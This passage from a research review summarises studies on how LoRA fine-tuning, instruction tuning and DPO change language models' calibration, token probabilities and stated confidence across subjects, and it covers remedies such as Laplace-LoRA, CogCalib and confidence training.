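| 95% | 0.05 | 0.86 | 15 (too high) |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.15 | 19 (too high) |

Confidence could spread to new questions in this way if training multiplied all the scores the model converts into probabilities by the same factor. Doubling the scores turns an 80–20 preference between two options into a 94–6 preference, whatever the subject and whether or not the preferred option is right. Real training doesn't scale scores so evenly, so only experiments can show how far the effect spreads.

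### Overconfidence after LoRA training

Early evidence came from Laplace-LoRA, a method Yang, Robeyns and colleagues introduced in 2023. After standard LoRA training produces a single set of weights, Laplace-LoRA uses the curvature of the loss to estimate which nearby weights would fit the training data almost as well, and averages the predictions over them. Where their predictions differ, the averaged prediction is less confident.

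*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for standard LoRA and Laplace-LoRA on Llama-2-7B. After standard LoRA training on a small set of two-option questions about the meaning of sentences, the model got 68% of new questions right, with a calibration error (ECE) of 30.8 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 99%. Its average loss was 2.75, whereas giving both options 50% every time would have given a loss of 0.69. Laplace-LoRA cut the calibration error to 7.8 points and the loss to 0.66 while changing accuracy by only about a point, which suggests that the high error and loss were not mainly due to gaps in the model's knowledge.

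Lin and colleagues propose Bayesian-LoRA, which learns a probability distribution over each of the two small LoRA matrices during training and averages the predictions from several random draws of those matrices. To test the method under distribution shift, when test questions differ from the training data, they tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested the model on other subjects.

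| Test questions | Accuracy, standard LoRA | ECE, standard LoRA | ECE, Laplace-LoRA | ECE, Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (tuned subject) | 77.7% | 9.8 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.7% | 15.8 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 67.9% | 22.2 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Computer science | 42.0% | 34.2 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 41.2% | 38.4 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
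| Law | 37.4% | 35.2 | 23.9 | 16.5 |
| Health | 48.3% | 34.2 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

The standard model's accuracy was 29 to 40 points lower on the four distant subjects than on OpenBookQA. Adding the calibration error to the accuracy suggests its confidence was only 5 to 15 points lower. Bayesian-LoRA removed about half to two thirds of the calibration error on these subjects, although Laplace-LoRA did better on engineering and on both sets of school science questions. The comparison doesn't include the untuned model, so we can't tell how much of the overconfidence about law or health came from the fine-tuning.

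### Known and unknown training questions

Researchers had already linked overconfidence in image classifiers to training that keeps lowering the loss for too long. Those classifiers started with no knowledge, whereas a language model can already answer many of its training questions correctly at the start of fine-tuning. If lowering the loss inflates confidence, training on familiar questions should inflate it more than training on unfamiliar ones.

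Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. They used Gekhman and colleagues' procedure to sort OpenBookQA questions by how well the model already knew the answers, and kept only the highly known and unknown ones. From these they built six training sets of equal size, with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% known questions. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on each set and tested it on new OpenBookQA questions, ARC-Challenge, and MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. They measured confidence as the highest probability the model gave to any candidate for the first token of its answer.

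Calibration tended to get worse on all three tests as the share of known questions grew. Replacing even a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones worsened it. Accuracy followed no regular pattern. The researchers found the same calibration trend in three other models, and in Llama3-8B when they trained all its weights instead of using LoRA.

The training curves match the proposed mechanism. When the model trained on known questions, its accuracy on OpenBookQA levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept climbing. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the model trained on known questions averaged more than 85% confidence in both its wrong and its right answers. Its discrimination (AUROC) was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

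An equal rise in confidence across all answers would leave AUROC unchanged, so either training on known questions made the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or training on unknown questions made it better. These two figures alone don't show which of these happened.

"Unknown" also has an unusual meaning for multiple-choice questions. A question counts as unknown only if the model never answers it correctly in the sorting procedure's 160 samples, and a model guessing at random among four options would almost certainly be right at least once. So for most of the unknown questions, the model must have strongly preferred a wrong option. In the formula above, $a$ starts at 0 for these questions, and the loss is lower when the model is less confident in its choice. Some of the benefit of "unknown" data may therefore come from correcting confident mistakes rather than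 teaching the model something new.

### Restraining confidence in familiar answers

An obvious remedy is to drop known questions from the training data, but this doesn't work reliably. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the known questions, calibration improved for a model tuned on ARC-Challenge and worsened for one tuned on OpenBookQA. They therefore developed CogCalib, a method that keeps all the questions but adds a penalty on confidence for the known ones:

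$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + I\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}, \qquad I = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } -\log p \le t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ is the penalty, $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength, and $p$ is the probability of the training answer. The method treats a question as known when its loss is low. It first trains the model briefly to teach it the answer format, because the model may give a known answer a low probability if the format is unfamiliar. It then updates the threshold $t$ during training, since the model keeps learning. This quick check agreed with the slower sorting procedure about 99% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 84% on open questions.

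The researchers tried three penalties. With label smoothing set to 10%, the loss is lowest when the right answer has a probability of about 90% instead of 100%. The second penalises large gaps between the model's scores for different tokens. The third, an entropy penalty, lowers the loss when the model spreads its probability more evenly.

For Llama3-8B, CogCalib reduced ECE by an average of 57% compared with standard fine-tuning, and by 65% on multiple-choice tasks alone. The next table shows results after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA. Its last four subjects come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

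| Test questions | Accuracy, standard tuning | ECE, standard tuning | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (tuned subject) | 84.8% | 11.2 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.1% | 13.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.1% | 18.0 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Business | 79.2% | 18.4 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| Culture | 79.5% | 17.6 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| History | 77.6% | 19.2 | 12.1 | 6.3 |
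| Psychology | 73.5% | 23.4 | 14.8 | 9.5 |

If the standard model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was between 96% and 98% on each of these tests, while its accuracy varied by 11 points. A user could then have learned almost nothing from its confidence about which subjects it was less accurate on. Label smoothing and the entropy penalty both helped on every subject, but label smoothing worked best close to the training data and the entropy penalty worked best further away.

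Distinguishing known from unknown questions also affects accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to all questions, or to a random selection of the same size, the models were less accurate than with CogCalib. Penalizing confidence seems to slow learning on questions the model does not yet know.

Confidence corrections made after training can fail on other tasks. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a sample of questions. Wang and colleagues tuned Llama3-8B on open questions that require several facts, then chose the constant using questions of the same kind. The correction raised expected calibration error (ECE) on OpenBookQA from 12.7 to 40.7.

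The paper reports similar gains for other models, but its results for Mistral-7B on other subjects are probably a copying error. They are identical to those for Llama2-13B and inconsistent with Mistral-7B's results on OpenBookQA.

### More false answers but better calibration

Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts made a model answer more questions wrongly, while Wang and colleagues found that it improved calibration. Both results can be true of the same model because accuracy and calibration are different measures.

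Suppose one model trains on facts it already knows and another on facts it doesn't, and both answer 100 new questions. The first gets 80 right and is 95% confident on average. The second gets 65 right and is 68% confident. The second model gets 15 more wrong, but its confidence is only 3 points too high, compared with 15 for the first.

The question format also differed. Gekhman and colleagues used open questions, while Wang and colleagues mostly used multiple choice. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Wang and colleagues removed the options from a set of medical exam questions, calibration again got worse as the share of known questions grew.

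The length of training may matter more, because Gekhman and colleagues saw most of the harm only once the model had memorised the unknown facts. In the simple formula, $a$ is 1 for any memorised fact, whether or not the model knew it beforehand. Unknown facts should therefore also push confidence towards 100%, but later than known ones. Zucchet and colleagues' small model also became overconfident as it memorised facts.

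If this is right, the improvement in calibration from training on unknown facts is temporary, and long training on them would leave a model both less accurate and overconfident. To test this, researchers would need to track accuracy and confidence on the same questions until the model had memorised every unknown fact. Users also may not notice any improvement in calibration, because a model can give its guess a low token probability and still state it without a hedge.

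### Stated confidence after training on other tasks

The loss acts on the words of the training answers. If those answers contain no confidence scores, this mechanism should raise token probabilities, but it doesn't directly predict how confident a model will say it is when asked. Prashant and colleagues measured this stated confidence on TruthfulQA after each of their three fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

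Their gentler training schedule, called FINCH, sets the learning rate to

$$\eta = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{\mathcal{L}}+\varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right),$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is a running average of the training loss and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. At a loss of 4, the steps are half the base size. At a loss of 0.25 they are twice the base size, unless they reach the maximum.

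| Fine-tuned on | Method | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy (points) | Change in Brier score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | Standard | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| Invented authors | FINCH | −2.6 | +9.1 |
| Chemistry | Standard | −5.9 | +1.4 |
| Chemistry | FINCH | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| Galician | Standard | −7.8 | +6.2 |
| Galician | FINCH | −4.0 | +3.3 |

The Brier score got worse in all six cases. The largest increases came from fine-tuning on biographies of invented authors, which the model can't have known. This looks like the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. Since lost accuracy can't explain most of the increase with FINCH, new facts seem to have disturbed the model's stated confidence more than the chemistry or Galician data did.

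This doesn't refute the loss-driven explanation, because none of the three datasets consisted mainly of familiar material. Prashant and colleagues deliberately chose tasks the model did badly on. Before training, it got only 29.2% of the chemistry questions right. A direct test would measure stated confidence after training on facts the model already knew.

The results also don't show that stated confidence rose. The Brier score worsens when confidence is either too low or too high, and Prashant and colleagues don't report the model's average stated confidence. The results do show that stated confidence can become less reliable without a loss of accuracy. In the chemistry experiment, a method that gives less weight to improbable words raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 2.2 points, but the Brier score still worsened by 6.5.

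Preserving a model's general abilities doesn't fully protect its confidence reports either. After standard training on the invented authors, the model's average score on four general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points. With FINCH it rose by 0.1, but the Brier score still got worse. This may be because FINCH takes its largest steps when the loss is low, when a model has little left to learn except higher confidence. That could also explain why FINCH had a slightly worse Brier score than standard training after fine-tuning on chemistry, although the 1.2-point difference may be noise.

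Prashant and colleagues separately tested whether the model could recognise falsehoods by giving it pairs of answers and asking which one was hallucinated. Standard training on chemistry lowered its accuracy at this task by 15.3 points, although its Brier score on TruthfulQA rose by only 1.4. Training on the invented authors lowered accuracy by 9.8 points.

### When confidence doesn't simply rise

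The effects of fine-tuning vary across models and tasks, but they should be similar if the loss always inflated confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports 216 comparisons across 12 confidence scores, six models and three tasks (translation, reading comprehension and mathematics). How well confidence ranks outputs on the tuned task declined in about half of the comparisons and improved in the rest, though only 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant.

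The same study followed individual answers from the first epoch to the end of training. For Llama 3.1-8B on reading comprehension, average token probability rose while quality fell in 51% of cases, and the reverse happened in 12%. For Flan-T5 on translation, token probability fell while quality rose in 80% of cases. The upward tendency from one epoch to the next was often weak, with token probability rising for 51% to 68% of answers, depending on the model and task.

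The probabilities can also shift a great deal while the model's top choices stay much the same. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned five models on a series of tasks and measured coverage, which works as follows. For each question, a program lists every answer $y$ that meets the condition

$$-\log p(y \mid x) \le q.$$

The researchers use separate examples to choose the threshold $q$ so that the list contains the right answer 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of new questions for which the list contains the right answer.

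Suppose the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 10%. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of a right answer from 12% to 5%, that answer is no longer on the list. Accuracy doesn't change, as long as the answer wasn't the model's first choice before or after fine-tuning.

Across seven series of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B lost 31 points of coverage, from 92% to 61%, but only 3 points of accuracy. Methods that protect accuracy did little to protect coverage. When Shihab and colleagues mixed earlier training examples into the hardest series, Llama-3 8B lost only 1.7 points of accuracy but still 22.8 points of coverage.

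After Pythia-1.4B was trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, its coverage on a quite different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 87% to 34%, against a target of 90%. Its accuracy on that task changed by only two points, but accuracy had started at 30%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so it had little room to fall. These figures also come from a single run. Later in the same series, coverage on some tasks rose to nearly 100%, so coverage drifted in both directions.

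These losses depend on keeping the old threshold. When Shihab and colleagues chose a new one for each task using 200 examples, the average loss of coverage fell to 1.5 points. This solves a practical problem for users of such lists, but it doesn't show that the model's probabilities are as informative as before. A new threshold can restore coverage by making the lists longer, even if the probabilities are uninformative.

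Fine-tuning can also make a model less confident. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) used LoRA to train seven models on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects. They then tested the models on 100 similar questions in each of six other languages, including Hebrew, Japanese and French, and recorded the probability each model gave to each of the four answer options.

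In Qwen3-4B, the entropy of these probabilities rose by an average of 0.42 bits, which means the model spread its probability more evenly. A rise of this size would, for example, lower a model's probability on its preferred option from 97% to about 89%, with the rest split evenly among the others. The average probability of the right answers stayed about the same, and accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

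The same training had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-120B. Its accuracy rose from only 45.3% to 78.8%, and its probabilities became more concentrated on the right answers. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly learned the answer format. The test used a different language but the same task, so neither result shows how the training would affect confidence on an unrelated task.

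A loss-driven mechanism can either raise or lower confidence. In the simple formula, training pulls confidence towards the model's accuracy on the training questions. If general instruction training has left a model overconfident, it should at first become less confident if it gets many of those questions wrong, while a model that is right but unsure should become more confident. Haj Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for only three epochs, so training may have ended before the model had memorised enough answers for its confidence to rise again. Recording its accuracy and confidence on the Arabic training questions after each epoch would show whether this happened.

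## What instruction tuning does to calibration

After its original training, a language model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer requests. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually has two main steps. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on a broad collection of requests and good replies. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request to make the model more likely to produce the kind people preferred. Its methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the model's replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs directly.

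Together, the two steps are the best-documented case of tuning that changes a model's confidence on subjects the tuning didn't target, though neither step is narrow. He, Cui and colleagues (2023) point out in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* that post-training dialogues contain little of the knowledge that MMLU's exam questions require. Post-training still raised the models' confidence on those questions, whether or not their accuracy improved.

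In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that post-training had worsened the model's calibration. The same year, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence post-trained models state can be better calibrated than their token probabilities. Developers now rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine reports on more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Most newer evidence therefore comes from small open models, which researchers can test before and after post-training.

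### More errors with high confidence

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five open models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 short factual questions. It measures confidence as the average token probability of each answer, and counts an error as high-confidence if this average is at least 95%. Each cell below gives the figure before post-training, then the figure after. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong.

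| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | High-confidence errors | Wrong, of high-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
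| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

High-confidence errors became 10 to 35 times as common, a ratio that is large partly because there were so few to begin with. The last column, which is more useful in practice, shows that someone who trusted only high-confidence answers would have been wrong 3% to 4% of the time before post-training and 11% to 26% after.

The rise in confidence is better established than the fall in accuracy. The paper's own breakdown by dataset shows Mistral-7B's overall accuracy rising from about 36% to 48%, and its high-confidence errors rising from 63 to 1,630. Calibration got much worse in both versions, but it is unclear whether the model lost any knowledge.

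Discrimination also became worse after post-training. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by agreement between repeated answers fell from 0.78 to 0.51, barely better than chance. The researchers also searched the models' internal activity for the right answers to questions the models had got wrong with high confidence, and mostly didn't find them. This suggests the models usually lacked the fact and gave their guess a high probability.

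### Preference training

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor calibration to preference training. If 60% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that matched their preferences would give the preferred reply 60% of the two replies' combined probability. Preference-trained models tend to give it more, which researchers call preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

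The DPO loss shows how this can happen. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The margin $\Delta$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred reply. With only one judgement per pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is negative for every finite margin, so a wider margin always lowers the loss. If many people judged the same pair and 40% chose the other reply, the average loss over their judgements would instead be lowest at the margin where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.6$.

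*The Alignment Paradox* includes a test after each stage of Tülu 3, a published post-training recipe for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Stage | High-confidence errors | Wrong, of high-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 63 | 4% |
| After instruction tuning | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

DPO added the most errors, but instruction tuning had already quadrupled them. Older results also differ on which stage matters. He et al. found that Mistral-7B's confidence on MMLU stayed level during instruction tuning and rose sharply with DPO, while Llama-1's rose throughout post-training. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu et al., 2023) found that instruction tuning worsened LLaMA-7B's calibration and that RLHF then did little further harm.

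*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on identical data. Qwen3-4B was well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning and less so after the other two. For DPO, the rejected replies were randomly chosen wrong options or, for mathematics and trivia, empty text. These pairs contained no disagreements between human raters for the model to exaggerate, so the shape of the loss function is a more likely cause of the worse calibration than the preferences.

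Huang, Li and colleagues tested this explanation by capping the margin. They gave the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B further DPO training, using 3,000 general preference pairs that had almost no overlap with the test questions. Without the cap, the model's high-confidence errors rose from 1,615 to 1,630 after one epoch and 2,409 after eight, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8% over the eight epochs. With the cap, it had 1,559 such errors after eight epochs and kept its accuracy.

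Even with the cap, calibration error rose from 0.279 after the first epoch to 0.363 after the tenth, compared with 0.410 without it. In Qwen3-8B, the margin didn't grow out of control even with ordinary DPO, and the cap made little difference.

Overconfidence can also arise without preference training. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) used only supervised fine-tuning and tested models on the same exam questions in 42 languages. After training on OpenHermes, a general instruction dataset, Gemma2-2B's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, but its calibration error rose from 0.051 to 0.317. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

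The effect varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error rose only from 0.023 to 0.071 after the same training, and Mistral-7B's fell slightly on a second, harder benchmark. For Gemma2-2B, 10% label smoothing during training brought the error back down to 0.044.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Post-training also teaches a chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU with and without the template. Without the template, instruction tuning raised calibration error, measured from token probabilities, by 0.131 on average. Using the template added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points without the template and another 1.1 with it, so lost knowledge can't explain this overconfidence.

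The template seems to matter more for open questions. In the counts from *The Alignment Paradox*, dropping the template removed about half of the rise in high-confidence errors for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. The paper nevertheless attributes most of the rise to the changed weights.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. They placed each of a question's four options in either the assistant's earlier message or the user's, and asked the model how confident it was in that answer. Average stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's message. When the model expressed its confidence in words, such as "high" or "very low", the difference was 27 points once the words were converted to numbers.

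The effect also appeared outside multiple choice. On mathematical word problems, the average gap was 10 to 19.5 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 was 8 to 22 points more confident in answers presented as its own.

Only one of the four answer options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers and 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Moving an answer into the user's message reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from a fault in how it assesses or reports an answer.

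The researchers compared the two framings only in instruction-tuned models, so post-training may not cause this effect. The framings also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. The effect can't explain why token probabilities rise, because a model assigns those while it is still choosing its answer.

### Less varied wording

Instruction-tuned models tend to write more uniformly, which might be connected with their higher confidence. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) looked for this connection in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, using three 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests. For each question, the models wrote five explanations of their chosen answer. The researchers measured how much the five differed from each other and what share of the word pairs were distinct.

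After instruction tuning, the five explanations resembled each other more in all nine combinations of model and test. The share of distinct word pairs rose in some combinations and fell in others. On a test of common sense, Mistral-7B became more confident in its answer while using more distinct word pairs on 62% of the questions. Changes in diversity didn't consistently match changes in calibration, so the study gives little support to the idea that less varied wording causes overconfidence.

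In the same experiment, calibration based on token probabilities worsened in all nine comparisons, but calibration based on stated confidence improved in six. On school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 82.2% of the time both before and after instruction tuning. Its average stated confidence rose from 49.2%, which was far too low, to 90.4%. This was closer to its accuracy, so the calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.330 to 0.085.

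Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence became less well calibrated, but they asked about all four options, three of which were wrong. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen. A model that becomes more confident in every answer can look worse calibrated when tested on all four options but better calibrated when tested only on its chosen answer.

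### Further tuning that reduces overconfidence

Fine-tuning can also make an overconfident model better calibrated. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four preference-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from general, medical and elementary science exams. They tested the calibration of the models' token probabilities on new questions from the same exams and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training.

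| Model | ECE, tuned exams | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 → 0.024 | 0.121 → 0.069 | 78.1% → 80.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 → 0.038 | 0.085 → 0.033 | 52.3% → 61.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 → 0.054 | 0.133 → 0.023 | 66.4% → 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 → 0.065 | 0.132 → 0.042 | 75.7% → 78.6% |

The ordinary supervised loss can explain the improvement, because it pulls confidence towards accuracy on the training questions. The Llama model started with 62% accuracy on the tuned exams and, if it was overconfident throughout, about 82% average confidence. A second version of the training, which also taught the model to predict the text of the questions, raised accuracy on those exams to 83% but left a calibration error of 0.090, even with an added penalty for miscalibration.

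The benefit extended beyond the tuned exams to ARC-Challenge, but that test is similar to them. It has the same multiple-choice format, and one of the training sets also covered elementary science.

Some of the same researchers later got less encouraging results. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the repair to the same four models with different data and settings. Calibration error was about 0.24 for every model, even on new questions from the exams used in training. When they trained on general instructions and tested on exams, the repair helped Llama and Mistral but made Vicuna and OLMo worse.

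Jin and colleagues also trained the models on PopQA, a set of questions about people, works and places, and tested them on TriviaQA. They measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed in meaning. Average calibration error was 0.085 without the repair and 0.133 with it. Choosing the best setting for each model reduced the error to 0.111, still worse than no repair. Label smoothing did much worse, with an average error of 0.646. The best average, 0.067, came from the authors' new method, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely while it learns the task.

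### What this implies for narrow fine-tuning

Post-training can shift a model's confidence on subjects, and even in languages, that the training didn't target, but this doesn't show that a small fine-tune would do the same. Tülu 3's instruction-tuning stage alone used about 940,000 examples, and two more kinds of training followed it. Zhu and colleagues also found that training only a small number of parameters limited the harm to calibration, while machine-written examples increased it.

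Most of the comparisons above start with a well-calibrated model that has had no post-training. In practice, developers often apply narrow fine-tuning to an instruction-tuned model that is already overconfident, so its confidence may fall at first.

Post-training also changes the form of the answers. He and colleagues separate this from the choice of answer by writing the probability of a reply $y$ to a question $x$ as

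$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\,p(F \mid x),$$

where $F$ is the reply's format, such as starting with the letter of an option. Suppose a model starts with a letter half the time, and chooses B in 60% of those cases. Its probability of replying "B" is then 30%. If fine-tuning teaches it always to start with a letter, that probability rises to 60% although the model is no surer of the answer. It has become more confident in B only if the 60% itself goes up. He and colleagues conclude that post-training fails to keep the two apart, so learning a format also changes how sure the model is of its answers. A narrow fine-tune with a fixed answer format could do the same, but a researcher who compares raw token probabilities before and after would also count the harmless part of the change.

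Fine-tuning on small datasets had mixed effects on calibration. Training on 3,000 exam questions improved calibration on another exam, while training on PopQA worsened it on TriviaQA. Training on the 3,000 preference pairs had almost no effect on high-confidence errors after one epoch but increased them by about half after eight. All three experiments used short factual questions and measured token probabilities or agreement between repeated answers, so they don't show how a small fine-tune would change the confidence a model states on a very different task.

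## The view that confidence reporting is a skill that transfers

Fine-tuning can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate on subjects the examples don't cover, if the examples teach it how to report confidence. On this view, reporting confidence is partly a general skill that a model can learn on trivia and use on legal questions. Training that damages the skill on one subject could then damage it on others, which might explain some of the unintended shifts.

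### How confidence training works

A list of right answers doesn't show how sure a model ought to be of each one. Steyvers and colleagues therefore took their confidence scores from the model's own behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on exam questions, mathematical word problems and trivia, in these steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question, with some randomness.
2. Find the most common answer and the share of the ten that agree with it.
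3. Look at all the questions with the same level of agreement, and work out how often the most common answer is right.
4. Shift this figure at random by up to five percentage points, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat a few fixed numbers.
5. Fine-tune the model to give its most common answer together with the resulting number.

One of the trivia questions is which English county Henry I was born in. Suppose six of the ten answers are Yorkshire, which is right, two are Kent and two are Dorset, so agreement is 60%. If answers with 60% agreement are right 45% of the time, and the random shift adds two points, the model learns to answer "Yorkshire" with a confidence score of 0.47. If six of the answers had been Kent, it would have learned to answer "Kent" with the same score. The training therefore teaches no new facts, and accuracy on new questions barely changed.

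The third step, mapping agreement to accuracy, is needed because agreement overstates accuracy. On the exam questions, eight matching answers out of ten might mean only a 35% chance of being right. When the researchers trained the model to state its raw agreement instead, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well (measured by AUROC), but its calibration error (ECE) was 0.27 higher.

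### New subjects

On new questions from the training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 and its AUROC rose by 0.17. The fall in ECE looks larger than it would on ordinary questions because the researchers had removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, and the harder ones that remained made the untrained model look especially overconfident.

The gains on other subjects were much smaller. ECE fell by 0.03 on average and AUROC rose by 0.05. The table shows the results for a model trained on all three subjects together.

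| Test questions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| Medicine | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| Law | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

AUROC improved on all three tests, but calibration got worse on TruthfulQA, possibly because of how the model maps agreement to accuracy. It learned this mapping partly from exam questions with up to ten options. This version of TruthfulQA has only two options, so the same level of agreement probably corresponds to a different accuracy.

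Calibration can also improve on a new subject without any gain in skill. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) changed how sure answers sounded without fine-tuning the models that wrote them. They sampled 20 answers to each question and fitted a curve that converts agreement among them into expected accuracy. A separate model then rewrote each answer, using hedges from a list that records how confident each phrase sounds. Three other models, standing in for human readers, rated how sure the rewritten answers sounded.

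The researchers fitted the curve on one dataset and applied it to the others. The table gives the average reduction in calibration error for five models.

| Curve fitted on | Tested on MMLU (exams) | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

The 62% is doubtful because the paper gives the matching fall in error as 0.207, which is larger than the models' average starting error on MMLU, 0.206. The other figures show that a borrowed curve always helped, and the curve from SQuAD 2.0 worked better on TruthfulQA than TruthfulQA's own curve did.

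This happened because the models were overconfident on all three benchmarks. Agreement exceeded accuracy by 18 percentage points on MMLU and 33 on each of the other two, so a curve that lowered confidence improved calibration. The same curve would worsen calibration on a subject where a model was underconfident. It also can't help the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. The rise in AUROC that Steyvers and colleagues found is therefore better evidence of a transferable skill than the fall in ECE.

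### New tasks

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether the skill transfers to a different way of reporting confidence, a comparison task in which the model is given two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. If a model uses the same internal measure of certainty for both tasks, training on one should improve performance on the other.

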